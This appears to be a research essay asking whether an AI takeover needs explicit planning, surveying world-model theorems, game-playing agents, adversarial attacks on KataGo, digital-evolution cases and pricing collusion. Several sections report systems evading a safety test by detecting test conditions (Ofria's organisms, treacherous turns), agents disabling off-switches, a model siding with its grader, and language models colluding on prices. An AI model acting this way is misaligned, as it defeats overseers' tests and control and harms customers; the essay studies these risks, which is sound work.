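Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action could lead to at most five states. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random behavior, with ten agents for each amount of experience. For agents with 500 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.171 using goals up to depth 10 and 0.155 using goals up to depth 600. For agents with 10,000 steps, the error fell from 0.066 to 0.031 over the same range,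 and it was already down to 0.034 with goals up to depth 50.

All the agents failed completely at some goals, so their worst-case failure rate was 1, which makes the bound meaningless. The method still worked because their average failure rate was low. This matters for real systems, which are usually good at many tasks and very bad at a few.

However, the agents in the experiment were planners that built an explicit estimate of the transition probabilities from experience and chose their actions using it. The experiment shows that an outsider can recover a model from the choices of an agent that has one. It doesn't test whether an agent trained without an explicit model, like the Pong network, would acquire one.

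### Agents that can do without a model

Richens and colleagues also prove that nobody can recover a world model from the choices of a myopic agent, meaning one that pursues only immediate results. This holds even if the agent is perfect at every goal it must achieve with its next action, because it only has to know which action is most likely to work. If pushing a door is more likely to open it than kicking it, the agent pushes, whether pushing works 90% of the time or 2%. The proof uses the case where all actions have the same effects. Every choice is then equally good, whatever the probabilities are, so nobody can infer the probabilities from the agent's choices.

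The Pong player isn't myopic in this sense, because training taught it to value points that arrive many steps later. But it does have only one goal. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, work out how much a policy reveals about an environment if it is the best policy for a single reward. For an environment with *N* states and *M* actions, about which we know nothing to begin with, the answer is exactly

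*N* log₂ *M* bits

This is the information needed to write down the policy, which picks one of *M* actions in each of the *N* states. With 20 states and 5 actions, that is about 46 bits, whereas a full description of the environment requires 1,900 independent probabilities. A policy can therefore be perfect for one purpose and contain only a small fraction of the information needed to predict the environment.

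### Chance, hidden information and changed environments

Several researchers have since relaxed the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided their failure rate is below one half. An agent with a failure rate of one half could toss a coin whenever it faced a bet like the one about the door, so we could learn nothing from its choices. Randomness also makes the estimates worse. For δ = 0.2, P = 0.5 and a depth of 51, the bound rises from 0.11 to about 0.21.

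Cifuentes also shows that the result holds even when the agent can't see which state it is in. This is because the goals have no time limit and concern the real states, whether or not the agent can see them. Only the agent's opening bet requires knowledge of its surroundings, because afterward it can wander at random until it reaches the right place. It may achieve the goal without being able to tell. If the goals were about what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, the agent could do perfectly without knowing any of the probabilities.

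Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, considers goals about what an agent observes and assumes only that the agent does well on average. A single yes-or-no bet then shows which outcome the agent's policy favors, but recovering the probability takes several bets at different odds. Nayebi adds that no theorem of this kind can prove that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test.

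*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that an imperfect agent can't be good at everything if its choices depend only on the goal and the current state. For any failure rate below 1, there is some deep enough goal at which such an agent fails more often. The paper therefore examines transitions one at a time to determine which ones an agent's policy reflects accurately. An agent can have a completely wrong model of parts of its environment that it doesn't rely on and still succeed because it is right about a few crucial steps, such as logging in to a website. But the paper's procedure takes the true probability of a transition as an input, so it couldn't certify an agent's knowledge of a step that nobody has tried.

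All these results assume that the environment keeps working in the same way. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, examines what an agent must know to cope when the environment changes. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where all the patients have received a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment on the patients. To keep correctly judging who is at risk, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that makes nearly the best decisions under a large enough range of such changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model, which describes what causes what as well as what tends to occur together.

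This supports the premise that learned responses tend to fail in new situations, at least when the agent's policy contains no causal information. But the changes in the proof cover every relevant variable in the environment, while a system attempting a takeover would only have to cope with the changes it met. The proof also applies only to decisions that don't affect the environment, such as a doctor's assessment of risk. A takeover would consist almost entirely of decisions that do affect it, though Richens and Everitt expect that the proof could be extended to these.

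### What the theorems imply about a takeover

A takeover is a single outcome, and the theorems are about competence across many goals. A system could in principle be good at bringing about a takeover and bad at almost everything else, and Harwood and colleagues' much smaller figure would then apply. But developers want AI agents that can carry out whatever instructions people type, and these agents are more like the ones in the theorems than like a Pong player. If Gillen and Barnett are right that ambitious projects constantly run into unfamiliar obstacles, a system that overcame them all would also need to be competent at many sub-goals.

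The assumption that probabilities never change is harder to defend, because people would respond to an attempted takeover. A trick that worked on one company might fail on the next if the first had warned it. We could keep the probabilities fixed by counting people's knowledge and defenses as part of the state. But then it would no longer be possible to get from every state to every other. People can't reverse a takeover, by definition, and an AI system may not be able to come back after they delete it.

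The proofs also assume that the agent can return to the same state and repeat the same action dozens of times. A system can send a thousand fraudulent emails in roughly the same circumstances, so the theorems may be informative about an agent that is good at fraud, but they are much less informative about steps that a system could take only once.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that, even where the assumptions hold, the theorems show that a policy contains predictive information, not that the agent uses it when acting. A researcher could recover the transition probabilities from a table that listed the best action for every goal and every possible history, but an agent that looked up each action in the table would never compare outcomes. If training had filled in the table, all of the agent's actions would be learned responses.

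*Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) proves the same point for agents that plan. An agent calculates its forecasts from information it already has, so forecasting can't lead to better decisions than the best rule that goes straight from that information to an action. The comparison ignores the size of that rule. The table would have to be absurdly large, since Cifuentes calculates that the number of goals grows doubly exponentially with their depth. A real network has to be far more compact, and a world model combined with a planner is one compact way to produce the right actions. This makes planning a plausible result of training, and researchers have found signs of look-ahead inside some game-playing networks, but these theorems don't prove that training produces it.

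A developer should therefore expect to find a world model inside a general-purpose agent, and finding one wouldn't show that the agent plans. Establishing that the agent had no such model would suggest that it couldn't pursue a wide range of long-term goals, though it might still be very good at pursuing one. Richens and colleagues suggest that overseers might use a model recovered from an agent's policy to check what the agent's plans would lead to, since the model should become more accurate as the agent becomes more capable. Overseers would need a way to recover the model that scales much better than querying the agent about each transition separately.

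Brooks's position only partly conflicts with the theorems. His robots had a few built-in activities, and nobody could give them an arbitrary list of sub-goals, so the theorems don't apply to them. A historical review also called *Intelligence without Representation* quotes a later statement in which Brooks allowed for "representations which are partial models of the world" and said he had rejected only the traditional kind, along with explicit representations of goals. Information that an outsider can recover only by posing hundreds of bets is hardly a representation of the traditional kind. The theorems do count against the hope that robots like his could become fully general without learning how the world works.

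In an attempted takeover, a system that relied on sensing in Brooks's way would do worst at steps that can't be undone, because it could observe the result only after acting.

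## How far learned responses carry an agent without search

Abram Demski thinks safety researchers should worry less about whether a system searches and more about how effective it is. In *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he uses "mesa-searcher" for what Hubinger and colleagues called a mesa-optimizer, a trained network that searches. His broader term, "mesa-controller", covers any trained system that effectively steers the world toward an objective, including one that works like a thermostat or has memorized useful actions. Demski argues that a mesa-searcher and some other mesa-controller are equally concerning if they are equally effective, because the consequences are the same.

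Demski also doubts that anyone can say where searching ends and memorizing begins. A program might try every possible strategy, or use rules of thumb to skip the unpromising ones. Someone can find a name in a phone book by opening it in the middle, discarding the wrong half and repeating. This still goes through possibilities, but takes only a few steps. Calculus can find the highest point of a curve without trying any candidates, though it still takes computation. A decision tree reaches its answer through a few tests, and a lookup table already contains the answer. Demski would count anything on this scale as a possible danger if it works well enough. Ngo objected that the term then covers every highly competent system, and Demski agreed to leave out those that are completely myopic.

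Demski also raises the opposing question of why a network would memorize highly effective strategies for an objective it was never trained on. A planner with the wrong objective can work out how to achieve it, but a system of learned responses must already have acquired its strategies, and training reinforces strategies for the objective that the developer rewards.

His answer is that real networks compress what they learn into simpler strategies instead of storing a separate response for every situation. A strategy that works in training can then lead an agent in the wrong direction elsewhere. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, start from the observation that trained agents often pursue unintended goals outside their training distribution. An agent can remain competent in a new setting while pursuing such a goal. Brown and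 Young studied more than 100 sequences of training tasks and tested the resulting agents in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

Demski also argues that if a system has picked up one harmful habit but has no explicit objective, there is little reason to expect its other harmful habits to serve the same end. This is a reason to doubt that such habits would produce a takeover, which would require many actions that serve the same end. Without a planner's objective to make its actions consistent, the system would have to get that consistency from training.

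### How values can contain a plan

When training does supply a consistent direction, learned responses can look remarkably like planning. Imagine a small game in which the player can take a coin worth 1 point, which ends the game, or pay 1 point for a key. The key opens a door, and behind the door is a treasure worth 10 points. An agent learns the game by the same update as the Pong network, with later rewards counting for 0.9 times as much at each step. After enough practice, its numbers settle at these values:

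- take the treasure: 10
- open the door: 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9
- buy the key: −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1
- take the coin: 1

At the start of a game, the agent compares 7.1 with 1 and buys the key. It gives up a point now to get more later, as a planner would, but its calculation at that moment doesn't involve the door or the treasure. The plan is implicit in the numbers, because each top-scoring action leads to a situation where the next action in the plan scores highest. The agent learned the sequence by going through it many times in training.

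If the game's designer removed the treasure, the agent would keep paying for a useless key until further training lowered the key's value below 1.

### A game of 20,000 steps

An implicit plan can be very long. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, an AI system that learned to play a video game in which two teams of five characters try to destroy each other's base. In a game of about 45 minutes, the system chose actions about 20,000 times, compared with roughly 80 moves in a game of chess. Each time, it had between 8,000 and 80,000 actions to choose from, and it couldn't see parts of the map far from its own team. In April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none.

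The system chose its actions without searching ahead. A network with about 159 million parameters took in the current situation and a memory of earlier ones, and gave a probability for each action. The system then picked an action at random according to those probabilities. Training made actions more likely if they turned out better than the network had estimated. It rewarded winning and smaller achievements such as collecting resources, so the network got feedback before a game ended.

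The system learned by playing against the latest version of itself in 80% of games and against older versions in the rest. It trained for 180 days spread over ten months. Berner and colleagues report that it trained on about 2 million frames every 2 seconds, which is about a dozen full games a second, or nearly 200 million games over the whole of training.

OpenAI Five's success is good evidence that learned responses can carry an agent through long tasks that allow mistakes. A Dota player can make many mistakes and still win, and usually has time to recover from them. If all 20,000 actions in a game had to be right, even an agent with a 99.9% chance of success at each would win only about once in 500 million games. A takeover might allow fewer mistakes than Dota does, at least in the steps where a mistake would reveal to people what was going on.

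The system also held up well against people who tried to find its weaknesses. OpenAI let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games. In 3,140 of its wins, the opponents gave up before the end. Only 29 of 3,193 teams beat it. It was much more robust than simple Pong agents, which can fail when their opponent merely stands still. Berner and colleagues had varied the characters and their equipment during training because they expected opponents to try many different strategies.

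But the public had to play by rules that the system had practiced. OpenAI Five could use only 17 of the game's 117 characters, and engineers wrote instructions for some decisions, such as the order in which to buy items. When the game's publisher changed the rules, the engineers adapted the network and trained it further. They did this more than twenty times, sometimes because they had changed the system themselves, and switched to a new version of the game eight days before the match with OG. OpenAI Five coped with new opponents, but it needed more training when the game changed.

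### Chess without search

Chess is a harder test of memorization, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that no one has seen before. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) trained networks to play it without searching. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest chess program of the time, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, which produced 15.3 billion scored moves. The networks learned to predict the scores from the position and the move. To play, a network scores each legal move and plays the one with the highest score.

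The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It also fully solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions had appeared in training, so the network can't have memorized most of the answers.

Programs that searched were still considerably stronger. The ratings below come from a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran between their own networks, Stockfish, and AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which both combine a neural network with search. These ratings aren't comparable with the rating against people. For AlphaZero and Leela, the rating without search is for the network that proposes moves, playing alone.

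| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2858 |
| Largest network of Ruoss and colleagues | 2299 | – |
| Stockfish, with the settings used to score the training moves | – | 2711 |

A lead of 400 points means the stronger player should score about 91%, counting a draw as half a win. Stockfish led the network trained on its evaluations by about that much, and AlphaZero and Leela with search led their own networks without search by even more. Ruoss and colleagues conclude that a network can learn a remarkably good approximation of Stockfish's search, but that scaling up alone may not close the gap.

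The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. When several moves all seemed certain to win, it could choose one and then another without getting closer to checkmate. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) report in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* that Ruoss and colleagues let Stockfish break the tie when the five best moves all had a winning chance above 99%. A planner that had found a checkmate in six moves would carry it out. The network scores each position afresh, so it can follow a plan only if its scores distinguish moves that make progress from moves that don't.

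Although the network didn't search while playing, its training relied on a great deal of search. Another program, Stockfish, did most of the forecasting beforehand, using the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing to score the moves, and the network learned to reproduce its results. No equivalent of Stockfish exists that could score billions of possible steps in a takeover. OpenAI Five is the better precedent in this respect because it learned from the outcomes of its own games, but it could lose millions of them and continue training.

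Search is easy to add to a network that plays without it. Schultz and colleagues trained a language model on four board games to keep track of the board, list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning after each. The model played strongly on its own. It reached grandmaster level at chess when an outside program used its estimates to explore continuations. It also improved when it learned to write out such an exploration itself before choosing a move. Showing that a network doesn't plan therefore reveals little about what it could do as part of a larger system.

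### Planning that nobody built in

A network can also look ahead even if its designers gave it no way to do so. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner and colleagues (2024) examined a version of Leela's network playing without search. The network keeps separate information for each square, so they could replace the information for one square and see how much the choice of move changed. In some positions, replacing the information for squares where later moves would land had an unusually large effect. In positions where the network had found a single best line of play, a simple program could predict the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity with 92% accuracy.

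This is good evidence that the network represents some of its future moves and uses them to choose the present one. It is weaker evidence of search, since a network could follow one promising line without comparing it with others. Leela's training used search to generate good moves for the network to imitate, which might have led it to look ahead.

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) examined an agent that learned from reward alone to play Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and one bad push can leave the player permanently stuck. The agent's network represented which way it would later push boxes across particular squares. It built up these plans over several rounds of computation, in a way that resembled searching forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at once. When the researchers altered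 the represented plan, the agent's behavior changed to match. The agent also solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving.

Some less direct evidence comes from a more open-ended setting. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) trained agents to look for food and survive in randomly generated arenas. The agents had memory but no planning component. They learned to explore systematically and remember where food was, and the researchers report that they also learned to plan ahead implicitly. The researchers could detect this only with analysis methods from neuroscience.

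A system without built-in search may therefore still plan. OpenAI Five's victories show that developers can get long, coordinated behavior without designing a planner, but the Sokoban result suggests that training sometimes produces a planner anyway. OpenAI Five had a memory that could have held something like the Sokoban agent's plans, so its victories don't show what an agent can achieve without forecasting. A developer who wanted to exclude planning would have to examine the trained network as well as the code around it.

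### When search makes the same mistake

Planners have weaknesses too. KataGo, the strongest open-source program for the board game Go, combines a network with search, as AlphaZero does. In *Analysing KATAGO*, Husna and Müller (2025) tested it on positions near the end of a game, where another program can calculate the perfect move. On 22 difficult problems from a book on the mathematics of Go, KataGo's strong network alone chose a correct move 58.2% of the time, and a small search of 100 steps raised this to 73.6%. The same search improved a much weaker network only from 40% to 43.6%, and a search a thousand times as large brought it to only about 60%.

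With more search, the strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell. In one problem, KataGo found a winning move after a modest search but switched to a losing move after a longer search. In another, only one move wins, and KataGo never settled on it. After 25,600 steps, it was spending almost all its search on a single losing move.

These errors arise because KataGo can't search every line to the end of the game. Its network estimates who is winning in the positions where the search stops, and those estimates guide the search to the lines that seem most promising. If the network can't distinguish won positions from lost ones, searching further may only reinforce a wrong estimate. Husna and Müller found that in the endgames KataGo got wrong, the network often hadn't learned the correct relative values of very similar moves.

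People can exploit such errors. Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained opponents to beat KataGo. According to the figures Husna and Müller cite, these opponents won over 99% of games when KataGo didn't search and more than 97% when it did some searching. They won through tricks rather than by playing Go well. The best-known trick is to lure KataGo into forming a ring of stones that they can surround and capture, a danger the network doesn't recognize until it's too late. Human experts learned to use this trick without a computer's help.

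Tseng and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defenses against the trick, including training KataGo against a succession of such opponents and using a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three, mostly with variations on the ring.

Planners can also fail in new situations. KataGo had the exact rules of Go and played at a superhuman level, but it still lost to a strategy outside its experience because it judged the resulting positions with learned responses. A system planning a takeover would have no exact rules for how governments and companies behave, so its forecasts would depend even more on learned judgments. But people trying to stop it would probably have far fewer chances to find its consistent mistakes than KataGo's opponents had.

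### A game with no shortcuts

Learned responses are almost useless for some tasks. One example is a game that uses a hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length string that looks random. Hash functions are quick to compute, but changing one letter of the text changes the result completely and, in practice, unpredictably. The player starts with a random string. On each of ten turns, the player adds A or B to the end, and the game replaces the string with its hash. The player wins if the first binary digit of the final string is 1.

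A player who chooses at random wins half the time, but one who can compute the hash function in advance can check all 1,024 ten-letter sequences in a fraction of a second and will almost certainly find one that wins. Checking just ten sequences gives a 99.9% chance of finding one. As far as anyone knows, practice without this computation doesn't help, because similar strings have unrelated hashes.

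If every game started from the same string, an agent wouldn't need search, because it could memorize the right letter for each of the 1,023 situations in which it had to choose. With a random start, there are far too many possible situations to memorize. A network might in principle learn to compute the hash function internally and compare the results, but then it would be forecasting the consequences of its choices.

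So forecasting is strictly necessary for some tasks, but it is less clear that a takeover includes one. People and software behave in patterns, and an agent can learn many of them from experience or from text. The closest a takeover comes to requiring forecasting might be in tasks that involve codes and passwords, which people design to have no pattern. Even there, an agent could have learned to respond by running an ordinary search program, which would do the forecasting.

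### What the agents had practiced

Most tasks fall between the hash game and Pong, and how well learned responses work on them depends on what training covered. OpenAI Five could practice Dota millions of times, but an AI would be unlikely to get more than a few attempts at a takeover if its failures were visible.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports an experiment in which the policy was just a table of probabilities for a limited set of actions. Some of the actions displayed a trait that earned no reward itself. Training made the trait more common when it tended to accompany good actions, which did earn reward, and less common when it tended to accompany bad ones. If none of the available actions displayed the trait, training could not change how common it was.

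Training therefore can't directly reinforce seizing power in a system that never does anything like it in training. But it could reinforce more general traits that ordinary tasks bring out, such as gathering resources or finding ways around restrictions. This partly answers Demski's question about where strategies for an unrewarded objective would come from. A real network, unlike a table, can also apply a habit outside the situations where it was learned.

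More varied training may favor habits that carry over in this way. *Physics of RL*, an essay based on a toy mathematical model, proposes that this happens with reward-seeking, in which an AI works out what will earn it reward and does that. In its simulations, reward-seeking became more likely as the number of different training environments grew, provided that it gave the AI an advantage on average and carried over between environments at least as well as more specialized skills did.

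Suppose a developer splits a million training attempts evenly among several environments. A habit that works in only one environment can be practiced in up to 100,000 attempts if there are ten environments, but only 100 if there are 10,000. A strategy that works everywhere can benefit from all million attempts, however many environments there are, if what the model learns in one carries over to the others. The essay contrasts this strategy with a model that memorizes good actions for every training environment and never thinks about reward. Its calculations rest on strong simplifications, such as sorting every attempt into one of two types. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help researchers test such hypotheses.

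The experimental evidence on reward-seeking is mixed. In July 2026, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported that as reinforcement learning went on, OpenAI's o3 model sided more often with what it believed its grader wanted. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect with Olmo 3, an openly documented model, and didn't find it. The two models and their training differ in many ways, so the effect may depend on how a developer trains a model.

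A model can seek reward without forecasting. A commenter on *Physics of RL* pointed out that a model could interfere with its own reward through carefully planned deception, or because it had done so slightly by chance and training had strengthened the habit. But forecasting works in many environments, so training varied enough to make learned responses useful in unfamiliar settings could also teach a model to forecast and plan.

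## Reaching new results by selection and by trial and error

Developers choose what training rewards, but they often can't foresee which behavior will earn the reward. Some of the clearest examples come from digital evolution, in which researchers copy computer programs with small random changes, keep the copies that score best, and repeat this for many generations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune et al., 2018) collects 32 stories of unexpected results from researchers in the field.

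Karl Sims wanted to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, so he scored them on their average speed over ten seconds. The creatures evolved to be tall and stiff, and got their speed by falling over. Another project evolved repairs for faulty programs and scored each repaired program by comparing its output with correct answers stored in text files. One variant deleted the files, and because of the way the test worked, it and its competitors then all got perfect scores. In a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board, an evolved player won many games by opening with a move an enormous distance away. The opposing programs enlarged their boards to include the move, ran out of memory and crashed.

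The tic-tac-toe player didn't have to know anything about its opponents' memory. Some players happened to make distant moves, those players won, and the next generation contained more of them. Each generation starts from the changes that survived earlier ones, so small lucky changes can add up to a result that would be extremely unlikely to appear all at once. Reinforcement learning works in much the same way, except that it usually varies one agent's actions instead of copying a population.

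### Organisms that played dead

One of Lehman and colleagues' stories is about passing a safety test. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist, was studying how simulated organisms cope with high mutation rates. The organisms were programs that copied themselves, and performing certain tasks let them run faster and so copy themselves faster. Ofria wanted to keep them from getting faster so that he could study how they became robust to harmful mutations. He therefore made the system pause at every mutation and measure the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment. If the mutant copied itself faster than its parent, the system deleted it.

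The copying rate in the main population should never have risen after that, but it stayed level for a while and then began to climb. Ofria eventually worked out that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some organisms had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those inputs, so they seemed harmless and the system let them through. In the main population, they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

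Ofria then gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the main one. This helped, but copying rates still rose. The organisms had evolved to perform the tasks that sped up copying only some of the time, at random. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of not performing it during the test, and if it got through, it could copy itself faster in the main population. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent and immediately deleting any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors.

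The test deleted mutants that copied themselves quickly while being tested, and those that happened to stop copying during the test survived. It therefore selected for fast copiers that it couldn't detect, even though no organism compared the consequences of copying itself during the test with those of not doing so.

Muehlhauser (2021), in *Treacherous turns in the wild*, counts this as a real case of a "treacherous turn". He quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's account, in which an unfriendly AI realizes that people will release it if it behaves well during testing, and reveals its aims only when people are too weak to stop it. Muehlhauser's own definition requires only that a system learn to detect testing, hide an undesired property during the test, and show the property at other times. The system doesn't have to realize anything. Ofria's first evaders fit this definition. The second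 kind don't quite fit, because they behaved the same way in both environments and passed the test by luck.

Some readers thought the comparison was misleading. They argued that a treacherous turn involves planning and some understanding of the testers, which neither the organisms nor evolution had. One added that Ofria could see the copying rate rising, whereas a real treacherous turn would come without warning. Another replied that one should expect to see early, failed versions of the problem in weak systems.

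The organisms passed a test meant to exclude them, although nothing in the system had predicted that they would. A developer therefore can't trust a test result just because the model doesn't plan. However, the AI Bostrom describes also waits, possibly for years, until it is strong enough to win. Selection would favor such waiting only if earlier variants had waited and benefited.

Learning methods also differ in how they respond to interference. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) compares evolution strategies, which score a whole policy by the total reward it collects, with methods such as Q-learning, which learns a value for each action. The Pong network used a form of Q-learning. If interference reduces the total reward, a policy that avoids the interference scores better, so evolution strategies can favor it. Q-learning doesn't account for this effect because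 its update is calculated as if the agent will be free to take the best action next. A reader of Muehlhauser's post quoted a summary of experiments by DeepMind researchers in small artificial worlds. In those experiments, methods that scored whole policies produced agents that disabled their off-switch and obscured their policy, while Q-learning agents did neither. When the agents had to behave well in a simulation before deployment, the whole-policy methods also produced behavior resembling a treacherous turn.

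### Programs that learned to keep prices high

Q-learning can still lead to outcomes that people would normally explain by foresight. When two firms charge high prices, each can usually gain in the short term by undercutting the other. Economists generally expect high prices to last only if each firm believes the other would retaliate against a price cut.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, tested whether simple programs would learn to keep prices up. Two simulated firms sold similar products, and each firm's program chose one of 15 prices in each period. A unit cost 1 to supply, the competitive price was about 1.47, and a monopolist controlling both firms would have charged about 1.93. The programs received only the two prices from the previous period, so there were 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. Each program had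 a table with a value for every price in every situation, 3,375 values in all, and updated it in much the same way as the Pong network updated its numbers. The programs chose prices at random at first and gradually experimented less. They couldn't communicate, and nobody programmed them to cooperate or gave them information about how customers would respond to a price.

Calvano and colleagues measured profits on a scale from 0% for competition to 100% for monopoly. The programs ended up between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how much they experimented. The average was 85% in the main set of 1,000 runs, 64% with three firms and 56% with four. The programs learned slowly, taking about 850,000 periods to settle with typical settings.

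The researchers then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. When both prices had settled at 1.78, for example, the other program responded by cutting its price to about 1.54. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The forced cut lost money in more than 95% of cases. Programs that couldn't remember past prices, or that gave little weight to future profits, priced almost competitively, as one would expect if high prices depended on the threat of retaliation. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned by trial and error to punish undercutting.

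Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute this conclusion. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and got similar high prices, with the same drop and recovery after a forced cut. Then they stopped the training and examined the finished tables. When they forced a program to *raise* its price, its rival lowered its price in 960 pairs, much as it did after a cut. In 914 pairs, the tables led back to the same prices, or the same cycle of prices, from all 225 situations, so prices would have recovered after any disturbance. Even pairs of tables filled with random numbers returned to their earlier prices 70% of the time.

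They also matched the programs with an opponent that would cooperate until a program undercut it and then charge the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut it. The response to price rises doesn't settle whether the programs were punishing undercutting, because a punishment rule could apply to any departure from the agreed price, including an increase. But programs that had learned to avoid retaliation would presumably not have undercut this opponent so quickly.

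Lopes de Moraes and De Losso then calculated the best strategy against each program's finished table, accounting for how the program would react. On average, this strategy earned 17.5% more than the programs did. The gain was smaller, at 10.4%, in five pairs trained until their behavior was stable, as in the original experiment. A single price cut followed by a return to normal usually lost money, as Calvano and colleagues had found, but a longer sequence of deviations would have been profitable. The programs never found it because they had stopped experimenting. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) likewise finds that prices lock in once experimentation ends.

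So the programs had learned to avoid one unprofitable move, but they missed a profitable plan that a planner with an accurate model of the rival would have found. Their coordination also depended on the partner they had trained with. When Calvano and colleagues gave trained programs new partners and let them continue learning, the profit measure fell from 85% to about 20%, then rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso changed the partners but kept the tables fixed, the excess of prices over the competitive level fell by 80%.

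Other economists doubt that such programs threaten real markets. *Artificial Collusion* argues that the programs learn to collude too slowly to matter to a firm, and only if competitors start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings. That much synchronization suggests that the firms explicitly agreed to it. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) adds that there is no evidence that firms commonly use Q-learning to set prices, and cites work in which the high prices disappeared with enough experimentation.

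The high prices in these simulations are well established, and they would hurt customers whether or not a threat sustained them. The experiments therefore show that trial and error can reach a stable, harmful result that nobody asked for. They are much weaker evidence about takeovers, because a takeover has to last while people try to reverse it, and prices that stay high only while nobody disturbs them don't show that trial and error can achieve that.

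### Language models that set prices

Language models reach high prices much faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had GPT-4 set prices for each of two firms in nearly the same market. The instructions told the model to maximize long-run profit and didn't mention cooperating with the competitor. Each period, the model received the results of up to 100 earlier periods and its own notes from the previous one. Within 300 periods, prices were well above the competitive level, and with one version of the instructions profits were close to a monopolist's. The result also held for the much newer GPT-5.2.

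The models sometimes wrote warnings in their notes about starting a price war. To test whether these warnings affected prices, Fish and colleagues went back to earlier points in the runs, replaced a model's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and had it choose again. Its prices rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by about the same amount. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two identical language-model agents tried various prices for about 75 rounds and then settled near $1.79. They often mentioned stability and the risk of a price war in their written reasoning.

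Part of the difference in speed may therefore come from forecasting. A program with a table has to try a price cut many times to learn its results, but a language model can read or write that a price cut might start a price war and act on that immediately.

But forecasting is neither necessary nor sufficient for high prices. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) studied a harsher market in which customers buy only from the cheapest firm. Language models that saw the full history of both firms' prices and set a new price every period kept prices high when competing against each other. Models that saw a summary of their own profits and only occasionally chose a new mix of prices moved toward the competitive level. Most conventional learning programs also ended up pricing competitively, though those that learned only from their own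 profits took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to do so. But one program that learned only from its own profits, and so couldn't recognize and punish a rival's price cut, stayed close to the highest allowed price when paired with a copy of itself.

### Learning after the weights are frozen

GPT-4's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stayed fixed throughout the pricing experiment. The model could adapt only because its prompt contained its notes and the results so far. Some networks trained by reinforcement learning also keep improving at a task after developers freeze their weights. These networks store what they learn in their changing activity, which carries information from one moment to the next.

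A network might be trained to play one set of slot machines after another, with a different machine paying best in each set. It might learn the rule "usually play the machine that has paid best recently, and occasionally try another". This rule is a learned response and involves no comparison of forecasts, but it lets the network find the best machine in a set it has never seen. Training may favor such a rule because it lets the network use what it finds out during a game, whereas the weights change only after the network has acted, often after a whole game.

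Abram Demski thinks this ability makes systems without search more worrying. A system of fixed responses can't work out a new strategy, but a network that has learned its own method of learning can adapt to unfamiliar situations and arrive at behavior that training never reinforced. Demski notes that the inner method might use a model of the environment even if the outer training method doesn't, and the network could then also plan.

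He also points out that some apparent learning may be recognition. Suppose a network has trained on weather records from many climates. After three wet days it predicts a fourth because it has identified the climate, which doesn't require learning anything new about weather. Similarly, a language model that does better at arithmetic after a few examples may only have recognized that the task is arithmetic. Demski considers the boundary between learning and recognition fuzzy, and didn't know which of the two the reinforcement learning examples showed.

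Training still limits what an agent can try if the agent is only recognizing familiar tasks. An agent that is really learning could fail and improve many times during a single assignment, whereas Ofria's organisms needed generations. Either way, a developer who tests a model on its first attempt may learn little about what it will do on its hundredth.

### How retries change the odds

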